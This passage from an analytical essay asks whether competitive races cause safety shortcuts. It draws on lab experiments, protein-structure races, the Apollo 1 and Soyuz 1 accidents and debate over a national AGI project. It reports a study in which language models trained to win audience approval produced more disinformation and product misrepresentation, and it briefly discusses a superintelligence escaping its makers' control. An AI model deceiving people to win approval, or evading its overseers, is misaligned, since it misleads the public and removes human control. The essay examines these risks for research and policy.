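The result of an experiment may depend on details of its design. To see how much, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (*Competition and moral behavior*, 2023) had 45 research teams each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They ran all 45 experiments at once, with 18,123 participants in total. Each experiment compared a competitive condition with a control. About half measured cheating or deception, and most of the others measured generosity or gifts to charity.

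On average, competition made behaviour worse by 0.086 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.027 to 0.144. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the competitive condition would behave worse than a random person from the control condition about 52 times in 100.

Results varied widely across the designs. Seven produced at least suggestive evidence that competition worsened behaviour, two showed an improvement, and the other 36 showed no clear effect. Huber and colleagues estimate that another design of the same kind could plausibly show anything from a harmful effect of 0.48 to a beneficial one of 0.31. The average also depends somewhat on the weaker experiments. When Huber and colleagues split the designs by the teams' ratings of one another's work, only the lower-rated half showed evidence of harm.

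Winning affected participants' pay in 35 of the designs but not in the other ten. In one of the unpaid designs, participants received symbolic medals for their rank and then chose whether to increase or reduce other group members' money. Huber and colleagues found no clear difference between paid and unpaid competition, but ten designs are too few to rule one out, and the paid and unpaid designs also differed in many other ways.

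In some paid experiments, adding a rival also added money. In one, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning ten pence for each correct answer they reported. People in the competitive condition received another 70 pence if they reported more correct answers than a randomly chosen participant. The control group could therefore cheat for profit without a rival, but the competitive group had both a rival and a larger possible reward, so either could explain any extra cheating. Offering the control group the same 70 pence for beating a fixed target would have separated the two effects.

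### A paid race with safe and unsafe moves

Unlike the two projects above, the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had people choose between speed and safety. They were paid volunteers recruited online. The main analysis covers 338 people, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also pays 1.4 units more that round, whatever the rival does. Each unit is worth two pence. The game lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player further ahead at the end wins 100 units, or £2, and players who tie share the prize.

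The winner, but not the loser, may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the condition. At the 60 per cent maximum, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds has a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

The rival greatly increases the financial incentive to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round game (the expected length) at the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 units each, which is half the prize plus one unit a round. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize with a 10 per cent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 units.

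A player with no rival, who was sure of the prize and earned the same amounts for Safe and Unsafe moves as in the race, would get 109 units by always choosing Safe. One Unsafe move would lower the expected total to 99. Someone who cared only about money would therefore take the risk against a careful rival but not alone. Fernández Domingos and Han always gave their participants a rival, so their experiment did not test how people choose when alone.

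Before collecting the data, the researchers registered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often at the 90 per cent maximum than at 60 per cent, but the rate was about 56 per cent in both conditions. They had also expected people's willingness to gamble, which they measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it did not. They later added a 10 per cent condition, where the rate was 64 per cent.

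Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe move, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. The evidence is weaker in the type of regression they had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, the estimate is less than half as large as in the main analysis and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

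The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next. This result is statistically significant in one of the two most detailed regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). After a round in which only one player chose Unsafe, that player was estimated to be less likely to choose it again if they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations may not be causal.

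Even a reliable effect of falling behind would be hard to interpret. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up can choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 units without risk. Some players who were behind may have chosen Unsafe to try to win, and others only for the extra payment.

Every participant had a rival and a cash prize, so the experiment can show how people react to a rival's moves when money is at stake, but not whether they would react the same way for a non-cash prize. The setback also harms only the player who took the risk, while many of the worries about AI concern harm to other people.

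### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. A model cannot spend its winnings, so the prize is only a number in its instructions. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. The human rate was 56 per cent.

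All the models faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs alone cannot explain why some took so many more risks than others. The instructions also described the company's executive, and changing that description from the most cautious version to the most risk-loving raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

Pham and colleagues also tried races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time respectively, so its risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rivalry.

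A model may also choose a move without being able to work out its consequences. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, it correctly answered 97 per cent of questions about the rules, but only 22 per cent of those about how a move would change the state of the game and 17 per cent of those about expected payoffs. The larger models may do better, but their choices are still weak evidence about how people or companies respond to incentives.

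### Sales, votes and attention

Another way to study the role of money is to keep the competition and change the prize. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for sales, votes or attention on social media. Each model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, a campaign statement or a post about a news story. Twenty simulated readers, played by another language model, said which version they preferred and why. Training then made the model more likely to write like the version most readers preferred.

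El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. They used a further language model to check for misconduct before and after training, with these results for the method that used both the readers' choices and their reasons:

| Prize | Type of misconduct | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Votes | Disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
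| Attention | Disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The experiment's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, refers to Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Both increased in both models, so misconduct rose in nine of the ten comparisons, the exception being Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell.

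This result is weaker evidence than it first appears that competition encourages dishonesty even when the prize is not money, because the models never received any money, votes or attention. In all three tasks, training rewarded them for writing text that simulated readers preferred. Only the subject of the text and the readers' decision differed, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether companies that want money behave worse than people who want votes.

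It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from rivalry. During training, each text competed only with another draft by the same model. A monopolist could use the same method to write more persuasive advertisements. El and Zou compare models before and after this training, so the increase in dishonesty may come from learning to persuade, whether or not there is a competitor.

In the sales task, at least, the model whose misrepresentation increased more gained less in sales. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 40 to 57 per cent, depending on the training method, but its share of sales against the untrained version rose by about half a percentage point at most. Llama's share rose by about six points, with a smaller increase in misrepresentation.

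### From volunteers to companies

The sums in these experiments were small. The French students earned about 15 euros for a 90-minute session, and the prize in the race game was £2. Charness and colleagues argue that if people cheat when so little is at stake, they will probably cheat more when the stakes are higher. Larger rewards could plausibly have that effect, but the costs of cheating would rise too. The students paid a few cents to cheat and faced no punishment, while a company that skips a safety test may face lawsuits and lose customers.

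The participants were also unlike the people who run AI companies. Charness and colleagues studied French undergraduates, and 44 per cent of the people in Fernández Domingos and Han's analysis were South African. Huber and colleagues point out that online participants compete with strangers, which may affect how much they care about the outcome. Executives at leading AI companies often know their rivals personally and probably had to be unusually competitive to get their jobs.

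A company's decisions also depend on more than one person. A chief executive may be willing to give up revenue for a scientific first when investors are not, and employees may refuse to release a model they consider unsafe. Participants in the experiments have no investors or employees to consider. The experiments can therefore show that people sometimes misbehave for rank alone, but not how often a company would skip a test for that reason.

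### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments tests all four combinations of prize money or no prize money and a rival or no rival in a task where people can gain speed by giving up safety. The race game could be adapted to do this. Some participants would play against a rival and others alone. Within each group, some would play for money, while the rest would receive a flat fee and see only their score and, if they had a rival, their rank.

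The setback would have to change, because it now takes away the player's earnings. If people on a flat fee had nothing to lose, they would have less reason to be careful than the others. The experimenters could instead promise a donation to charity and cancel it if a setback occurred. The possible harm would then be the same in all four conditions and would be an externality.

The experimenters would also need to keep the expected prize equal for lone players and players with a rival. A player with an equally good rival has about a 50 per cent chance of winning, so a lone player who always received the £2 would have more to gain. A coin toss could decide whether the lone player gets the prize, much as Gan's model removes the contest by awarding the prize at random. The extra payment for each Unsafe move would still give lone players a financial reason to hurry.

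Suppose, for illustration, that people chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time with neither money nor a rival, 30 per cent with money alone, 35 per cent with a rival alone, and 60 per cent with both. Money would then add 10 percentage points for people playing alone and 25 for people with a rival. A rival would add 15 points without money and 30 with it. The interaction is the difference between the two effects in each comparison, which is 15 points in both cases.

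## Protein structures: a race for scientific credit

Biologists who work out the shapes of proteins often race for the credit of publishing first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) analysed about 20,000 of these projects to see whether the competition makes the work worse. Unlike the volunteers in laboratory races, these scientists had their careers at stake. Some also had much less reason to hurry than others, which allows a comparison.

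### How biologists solve a structure and get credit for it

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape, biologists usually grow crystals of the protein, fire X-rays at them and build a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. They can improve the model by growing better crystals or spending longer on it, but at some point they have to decide it is good enough.

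They then upload the structure to the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. The archive keeps it confidential until the paper comes out, so two teams can finish the same protein without knowing about each other. Software checks the quality of every structure in the same way. To measure how well the scientists did the work, rather than how important the protein is, Hill and Stein combine three of the software's measures: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits data that the scientists set aside for testing, and how many of the protein's bond angles are implausible.

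The reward for publishing first is smaller than most biologists think. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) identified 1,611 races in which both teams had finished before either result was public. The losing paper received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years, or about 44 per cent of the pair's total. The biologists surveyed thought that being scooped would reduce their citations by 59 per cent. They also put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 per cent, when it was about 3 per cent.

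### Why important proteins might get less care

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same protein, and neither can see how far along the other is. A scientist who spends more time on the structure improves it but is more likely to come second and get less credit.

Suppose another month of work would bring a scientist 5 per cent more credit for a structure. With no rival, they would do the extra work unless they were very impatient. But if the delay also raised their chance of coming second by 20 percentage points, and second place brought half as much credit, the added risk would reduce their expected credit by at least 10 per cent. That is more than the extra work would add, so they would do better to publish now.

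A scientist with no rivals would spend as long on an important protein as on a minor one. Doubling the credit doubles both the gain from better work and the loss from waiting, so the best time to stop doesn't change. In this model, a larger prize lowers quality only by attracting rivals. Scientists put more effort into starting projects that promise a lot of credit, so each scientist on such a project is more likely to have a competitor and has more reason to rush.

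### Faster and worse

Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, using only facts available before anyone had solved the structure, such as the species the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with proteins at the 10th.

About 6 per cent of the low-potential structures were in a race that ran almost to publication, and the rate for high-potential structures was nearly 4 percentage points higher. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, counting from the X-ray session to the upload. Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a random high-potential structure would be worse than a random low-potential one about 69 times in 100.

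To check whether careless scientists prefer famous proteins, Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same person. The quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant. Important proteins may also be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, reduced the gap by only a tenth, but proteins can be difficult in ways that size does not capture.

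### Scientists with less reason to race

About a fifth of the structures came from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task was to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other laboratories, so they had much less to lose if somebody else published first. If important proteins are simply harder to work with, these groups should have as much trouble with them as other laboratories do.

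| Change from a low-potential to a high-potential protein | Other laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray session to upload | 2.5 months shorter | 2 months longer |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

Structural genomics groups spent more time on the more important proteins, while other laboratories spent less. Both did lower-quality work on these proteins, but the drop was much smaller in structural genomics. For the least important proteins, where a race was unlikely, both did about equally good work.

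Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the harm from racing is the difference between the two declines, about 0.4 standard deviations. For this estimate, they assume that the whole decline in structural genomics occurs because important proteins are harder. They regard 0.4 as a cautious figure because structural genomics groups did publish occasionally, so racing may have caused some of that decline too.

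An older study, *Case-controlled structure validation* (Read and Kleywegt, 2009), found much less difference. It matched each structural genomics structure with a conventional one of similar size, date and X-ray resolution (the level of detail in the data), and the two sets were of similar quality. It also compared papers in five leading journals, where competition should be fierce, with papers elsewhere. Matching removed about two-thirds of the gap between the two groups of papers in how well the models fitted the test data.

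However, resolution is one of the three measures in Hill and Stein's index, and scientists can often improve it by spending more time on their crystals. Comparing only structures with equal resolution hides any harm that racing does while scientists are preparing crystals. Read and Kleywegt's result suggests that if racing lowers quality, it does so mostly by making scientists settle for poorer crystals, and less by making them careless with the model afterwards.

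Read and Kleywegt also mention that structural genomics groups may be stricter about which projects they continue. If they were especially quick to give up on important proteins with poor crystals, the structures they completed would look better for a reason unrelated to racing. These groups were also under pressure, since there was concern at the time that demands for productivity would lower their standards. The comparison is therefore between more and less racing, and neither group had unlimited time.

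Speed alone is a poor sign of a shortcut here. Structural genomics groups were more careful than other laboratories, yet they took about seven months on average from X-ray session to upload, while the others took 20. The others were slower largely because they were also writing a paper.

### Telling scientists that they have a rival

Rivals in the archive were not assigned at random, so Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They randomly chose which biologists to tell that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and told the others that this was very unlikely. They told neither group anything about money or the importance of the project.

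Biologists who imagined a rival said they would submit a paper after 11 months, while those without one said 17 months. They also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating the main experiment or reviewing the computer code. Their average score on a list of six precautions was 3.4 per cent lower, and their scores for repeating or adding experiments were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

The effect on checks is small next to the effect on time, so much of the reduction in time may have come from working harder or attempting less. The scientists also reported only what they thought they would do, and about nine in ten of those invited did not complete the survey. Still, the direction of the effects fits the evidence from the archive. When Hill and Stein asked more than 8,000 researchers across several sciences the same questions, a likely rival shortened the planned work in every field and reduced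 the planned checks in nearly all.

### Doing the work twice

A rough structure is sometimes enough, for instance to understand in general terms what a protein does. Designing a drug to fit the protein requires a more detailed structure, and about 35 per cent of the structures from laboratories outside structural genomics did not meet a common standard for drug design.

Other scientists usually improve the lower-quality structures later. Their structures of the same proteins closed about three-quarters of the gap between the original quality and the quality Hill and Stein would expect from structural genomics groups. But improving a structure generally means growing new crystals and starting again, and a better version took 3.1 years on average to appear.

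Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. Other assumptions about the cost per structure give a range of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The high figures count every repeated structure as a result of racing, including many that were no better than the original. The low figures count only those that fully made up the lost quality, but some of these might have appeared anyway as equipment improved.

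### Whether credit is deferred income

The obvious objection is that scientists want credit because it pays. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill describes credit as something "that I can turn into salary from a university". Credit also helps scientists win grants, and those without a permanent post need it most. Hill and Stein found that early-career scientists who lost a race were 12 per cent less likely to publish anything in medicine or the life sciences over the next five years, so losing may have ended some of their careers.

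Wanting a salary is not, strictly speaking, profit-seeking, because the money goes to the scientist rather than to the laboratory or its owners. But this answers the objection only by definition, since people can be tempted to rush by a salary just as they can by a dividend.

The structural genomics groups provide a better answer. Their scientists also drew salaries and depended on grants, yet they did not rush the important proteins. Their funders were paying for a broad collection of structures, so their income depended less on beating other teams. A wish for income was therefore not enough to cause the rushing. The income also had to depend on coming first. (People who care less about fame may have chosen these jobs, which would weaken the comparison.)

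Also, nobody sells the structures. The archive gives them away, and patents on them were rare even before the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 against patenting natural products. A biologist who delays a structure therefore loses very little unless somebody else is working on it, whereas a company that delays a product would lose sales even without a rival.

In Hill and Stein's data on races, about 15 per cent of the scientists worked at companies or nonprofit research laboratories, and the share was slightly higher among projects that were not in a race. This group is unlikely to explain the results, because its own gap would have to be more than two standard deviations to produce the overall gap of 0.4 standard deviations by itself.

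Commercial value could still influence which proteins biologists race over. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race than proteins from other species. Hill and Stein use this difference as a further test and find that the extra competition lowers quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. But biologists compete over human proteins partly because they may lead to medicines. The money from those medicines may go to a drug company rather than to the biologist, but it still helps explain the race.

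Even if the objection is right, the case shows that racing can lower the quality of work that nobody sells, in organisations with no shareholders. It does not prove that scientists would rush for credit that brought them nothing else. The French students who paid for a better rank at a flat wage are more direct evidence that people pursue rank for its own sake, though very little was at stake for them. Comparing professors in permanent posts with junior scientists who lack them might show how much of the hurry comes from worry about income.

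### What applies to AI

Rushing a protein structure lowers its quality but seldom endangers anyone, so most of these cases are not safety shortcuts in the full sense. Anyone can look up a structure's quality and decide whether to rely on it, and a later team can replace it. If an AI company releases a model that helps someone cause a serious accident or attack, a safer version three years later will not undo the harm. Outsiders also have no agreed, automatic score for how carefully a company tested its model. The billions spent on repeating protein work therefore don't show how much harm racing could do in AI.

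The tendency of important problems to attract more rivals seems more likely to carry over to AI. If several companies want the same powerful ability, the incentive to hurry will be greatest for the models where care matters most. Scientists also rushed even though the loser of a race got nearly four-fifths as many citations as the winner. AI companies may therefore still race harmfully in a market where several of them can make money, particularly if executives overestimate their rivals as badly as the biologists did.

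The biologists' experience also suggests remedies that don't change people's pay. Several journals now promise not to reject a paper because a competitor has just published the same finding. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* supports this approach with a simulation of competing scientists, in which competition did less damage when publishing second was better rewarded. An equivalent remedy for AI would have to reduce a company's advantage from releasing first, which journals cannot do.

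Structural biologists also once had an informal truce. According to Hill and Stein, when a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left that protein alone, so the team could finish the model without fear of being beaten to it. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer, and biologists now keep quiet about what they are working on.

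## The moon race and proposals for a national AI project

Governments also race, usually for prestige, military power or the chance to keep a technology from an adversary. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union competed to put people on the moon, and in the first four months of 1967 each had a fatal accident with a new spacecraft. Neither the Soviet programme nor NASA, the American space agency, had shareholders, but NASA bought its spacecraft from profit-making companies. Some people now want the US government to run the development of the most capable AI, which would make it more like one of these programmes.

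### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, about three weeks before the first crewed Apollo flight was due, the astronauts Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing the launch in their spacecraft on the pad in Florida. A fire broke out in the cabin, which held pure oxygen at slightly more than normal air pressure. The fire burned for less than half a minute, and all three men died from breathing toxic gases. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove, and because it opened inwards, the pressure from the fire held it shut.

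The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* (204 was the flight's number) describes several long-standing faults. Corrosive, flammable coolant kept leaking from the cooling system's joints. Technicians had repeatedly removed parts of the system that controlled the cabin's air and temperature. When the spacecraft reached NASA, 113 significant engineering changes were still outstanding. The wiring also had defects, and the board thought an electrical arc had probably started the fire, although it never found the exact source.

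The greatest danger came from combining pure oxygen, flammable materials and a possible spark. The board judged the test "extremely hazardous" but found that the organisations responsible for it had not realised this. No fire, rescue or medical team was standing by.

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences blamed the accident on complacency in its report, *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968). NASA had used pure oxygen in its two earlier crewed programmes without a disaster, and its officials believed they had eliminated every source of ignition. They had even commissioned research on fires in oxygen. The committee could find no other explanation for why hundreds of highly trained people, including the astronauts, had missed the danger.

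If the committee was right, the oxygen test was not a safety shortcut, because nobody expected it to be especially risky. Some precautions were also missing for reasons other than haste. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but feared it might open by accident in space, and had left out a fire extinguisher partly because the fumes could harm the crew.

Some evidence suggests that the schedule mattered. NASA's administrator, James Webb, told the committee that the redesigned spacecraft included improvements that NASA had known about before the fire but could not have made "without major change in the whole schedule". This comes close to admitting that NASA took a shortcut. Webb said the redesign included removing as much flammable material as possible, but his wording leaves it unclear whether NASA had put off that change or only learned from the fire that it was needed.

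The test was also rushed. Staff received 209 pages of revised procedures the evening before and four more pages that morning. Managers went ahead on an oral agreement, without completing and signing the list of conditions that had to be met first. The board concluded that the late revisions kept people from learning the procedures properly but did not contribute to the accident.

### The contractor and its customer

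North American Aviation, a profit-making company, built the spacecraft. In late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the director of the Apollo programme, led a review of the company because its work was late and over budget. NASA's *Phillips Report* (1965) found that the first crewed spacecraft had slipped by more than a year and that the work fell below NASA's quality standards. The company's inspectors missed many defects that NASA's inspectors found. Hardware left the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do, and the testing programmes were "delayed and compromised".

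Some of this is consistent with a profit motive. Phillips's team found that North American's head office focused mainly on the finances, cost estimates and bids of the division building the spacecraft, and took little interest in how well it was serving NASA. Two senators, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, later suggested that the company may have felt safe because NASA had no other contractor to turn to once it had awarded the contract. On that view, a profit-seeking firm without a competitor was working for a customer that was in a race.

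However, NASA, the customer, was cutting back on test hardware too. In a letter that NASA has published with the review, George Mueller, who ran its human spaceflight programme, listed changes the agency had made because North American was late, including dropping seven test and flight spacecraft to limit costs and relieve the schedule. His main complaint was that the company was too slow. A contractor under that kind of pressure may cut corners to satisfy its customer, whether or not its shareholders are demanding higher profits.

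NASA also had a financial reason to hurry, although it made no profit. American Spacecraft's *Searching for Order* describes how Mueller argued to Congress and the budget office that a slower programme would cost more, because NASA would have to pay its workforce for longer. A public agency with a limited budget therefore still has to pay for delays, even though it has no shareholders.

It is unclear whether the company's failings contributed to the fire. NASA officials testified that the problems Phillips found had nothing to do with it. Their testimony deserves some caution, since officials had earlier told Senator Walter Mondale that they knew of no such report. Brooke and Percy pointed out that the spacecraft that burned was on the production line during the review, but they declined to conclude that the problems had contributed to the fire. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays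 a Senate memo about the review, says that it had "little direct bearing" on the disaster.

### Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1 on 23 April 1967, less than three months after the Apollo fire. Three more cosmonauts were to follow a day later in a second Soyuz and dock with his ship. Two of them would then cross to it in spacesuits, practising a manoeuvre that a moon landing might require.

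No Soyuz had yet flown successfully. *Fifty years later*, a history in The Space Review based on Russian archives, diaries and recordings of the mission, describes three failed attempts without a crew. In November 1966, the first craft could not orient itself for its return and was lost. The second attempt ended in an explosion that destroyed the launch pad. Recovery crews found the third craft at the bottom of a lake with a hole in its heat shield.

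The obvious next step was another uncrewed flight, and the engineers debated through February and March whether to make one. Most favoured sending a crew. At least three senior figures, including Ivan Prudnikov, objected at various stages and were outvoted. Prudnikov thought the improved heat shield needed more testing. On 14 April officials heard reports of at least 101 anomalies in the two spacecraft. The next day Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of training the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident of success but did not have strong enough grounds to object to the launch.

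The Space Review describes immense pressure to fly soon. The Soviet Union had not put anyone in space for two years, while NASA had flown ten crewed Gemini missions. May Day was approaching, and the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution was later that year. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, and Dmitrii Ustinov, the party official overseeing the space programme, wanted the flight to go ahead.

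Vasilii Mishin, the chief designer, gave a different account in 1990. He said politicians had always hurried his engineers, but that no one responsible for a spacecraft system would have approved the flight without being sure that system worked. Mishin had his own reputation to protect, and the diary and the list of anomalies make his account hard to accept in full.

Soon after launch, one of Soyuz 1's two solar panels failed to open and a sensor for steering the craft did not work, so the controllers cancelled the second launch and brought Komarov home early. During the descent the main parachute stuck in its container. The reserve parachute then tangled with the small parachute that should have pulled out the main one, and the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

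The official investigation concluded that air pressure inside the capsule had squeezed the parachute container and jammed the parachute. None of the three earlier craft had revealed this, because one broke up before landing, another never left the ground, and the hole in the third's heat shield let the pressure equalise. Four drop tests did not reveal it either. Boris Chertok, a senior engineer, later described another explanation that had circulated among his colleagues, that workers had heat-treated the capsules without the proper covers, leaving the inside of the containers rough and sticky. Some factory workers deny this. On either account, the second Soyuz probably had the same fault, which would have killed its crew too.

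More dramatic stories about the flight have much weaker support. In one, Komarov knew he would die but flew to save his friend and backup, Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space. In others, the Soviet premier wept while speaking to him in orbit, and Komarov screamed at his superiors as he fell. Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* traces the new claims in *Starman*, the book that popularised these stories, to one former KGB officer whose account nobody had verified. The recordings show Komarov speaking calmly to the controllers, and no ground station was in range to hear him in the last minutes. In a reply published by SpaceNews, the book's writers accepted that it probably contained mistakes but maintained that political pressure had pushed the engineers too far and too fast, a claim that better sources support.

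### Comparing the accidents

The American and Soviet programmes both put crews into spacecraft with defects that their engineers knew about. The Soviet case shows that this can happen without shareholders or profit-making contractors, and with far more at stake than in the protein races.

Soyuz 1 is the better example of a safety shortcut. Engineers proposed another uncrewed flight, but their superiors decided against it despite doubts about the spacecraft. None of the engineers who objected was worried about the parachute, whose failure killed Komarov. But an uncrewed Soyuz that came down with its heat shield intact would have tested the parachute under the conditions that made it jam, so skipping that flight probably led to his death.

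It is harder to say how much of the Soviet hurry came from racing. A spectacular flight near May Day would have pleased the leadership even if the Americans had no space programme. The Apollo fire had also stopped American crewed flights, so the Soviet engineers could have taken time for another test more easily in April than in January. Kamanin told Warsaw Radio in March that unnecessary haste had killed the American crew and that his own side was in no such hurry. The Soviets launched anyway, which suggests that the anniversaries mattered as well as the Americans' lead.

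The Space Review adds another cause, perhaps the most important: the Soviet system discouraged dissent. Neither racing nor profit-seeking fully explains this. If the Soviet programme was more reckless, the reason could be its politics, its more limited experience of docking in orbit or the death of its founding chief designer in 1966. Comparing the two countries therefore can't show whether profit made the American programme safer or more dangerous.

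Two accidents also cannot show how much racing raises the risk. People remember these flights because they ended badly, and new spacecraft are dangerous even when nobody is in a hurry. Estimating the effect would require a comparison with a similar programme that had no rival, as Hill and Stein compared ordinary laboratories with structural genomics groups.

The aftermath of the Apollo 1 fire shows that a government in a race can slow down once the danger is obvious. By January 1968 NASA expected its first crewed Apollo flight to be about 17 or 18 months late, and the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences found no fault with the delay. The committee still defended the target of landing by the end of 1969, saying that without a schedule the programme would keep needing more time and money. Senators Brooke and Percy added that missing the date for the sake of safety would be no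 disaster. NASA met the target and won the race. But it slowed down only after three astronauts had died, and the Soyuz 1 crash had also delayed the Soviet programme.

### What a national AI project would change

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States start a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

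A government-owned AI project would have no shareholders hoping to profit from an early release. If it also absorbed the leading American laboratories, they would no longer have to race one another. But the project would still have foreign rivals, and its leaders and scientists would want the prestige of being first. It would probably also buy chips, data centres and engineering from private companies. A contract that paid those companies for meeting deadlines would give them a reason to hurry, even if the project itself made no profit.

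Replacing several companies with one government project may not make the race less dangerous. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, suppose that teams' capabilities vary over the same range as their safety levels (μ = 1). A race between two governments that each consider losing as bad as an AI disaster is then exactly as dangerous as a race among five companies in which the losers receive 60 per cent of the winner's reward.

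The main argument for a national project is that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has predicted that countries with superintelligence will have "complete dominance" over those without it. If that is right, letting an authoritarian state build it first could be intolerable, and the United States might not want to leave the outcome to companies.

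Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out a safety argument for a single project before arguing against one. On this argument, combining the computing power of all the Western laboratories could lengthen their lead over China. The project could then slow down between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety research would be especially valuable. A company with a domestic competitor a few weeks behind would find that much harder.

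### Why a state might not want to win

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about their own survival. They describe three dangers that a country would have to overcome to benefit from winning.

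An American national AI project might be attacked before it finishes. If it threatened to make China's and Russia's nuclear weapons useless, either country might sabotage or bomb its data centres, even at the risk of war. The project could avoid this if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but that would contradict the assumption that states are well informed. Secrecy could also work in principle, though it is probably impossible for a project so large. Rivals might also hold back because they expected to win, but then the United States could not count on winning.

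The country might also lose control of what it built. A system powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its makers if it did not obey them. Katzke and Futerman add that AI brings a decisive advantage only if it improves very quickly, since otherwise other countries could keep up. Loss of control also seems most likely during rapid improvement, and a race leaves less time to prepare for it.

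Even if the system obeyed, it would give the people in charge enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman think this would probably destroy the liberal democracy the project was supposed to defend, particularly if the government had built the system quickly and in secret.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each state would most like both to hold back, and races only because it expects the other to race. The firms that Choi and colleagues describe are in much the same position when an early release would win only 60 per cent of the market. An agreement in such a case doesn't need large penalties, but each side must be able to check that the other is keeping to it. Katzke and Futerman believe such checks are feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

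The argument is strong against people who want to race because they fear for their country's survival, but it has two weak points. First, rulers may not rank the outcomes as Katzke and Futerman do. A leader who expects to control the system may welcome the concentration of power at home and so prefer winning to mutual restraint. The moon race also gives reason for doubt, because both governments took deadly risks largely for prestige. Second, restraint may be hard to verify. In 2026 the companies building the most capable models also sell AI to the public, so an inspector might struggle to tell a superintelligence project from work on the next commercial product.

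### One project or several

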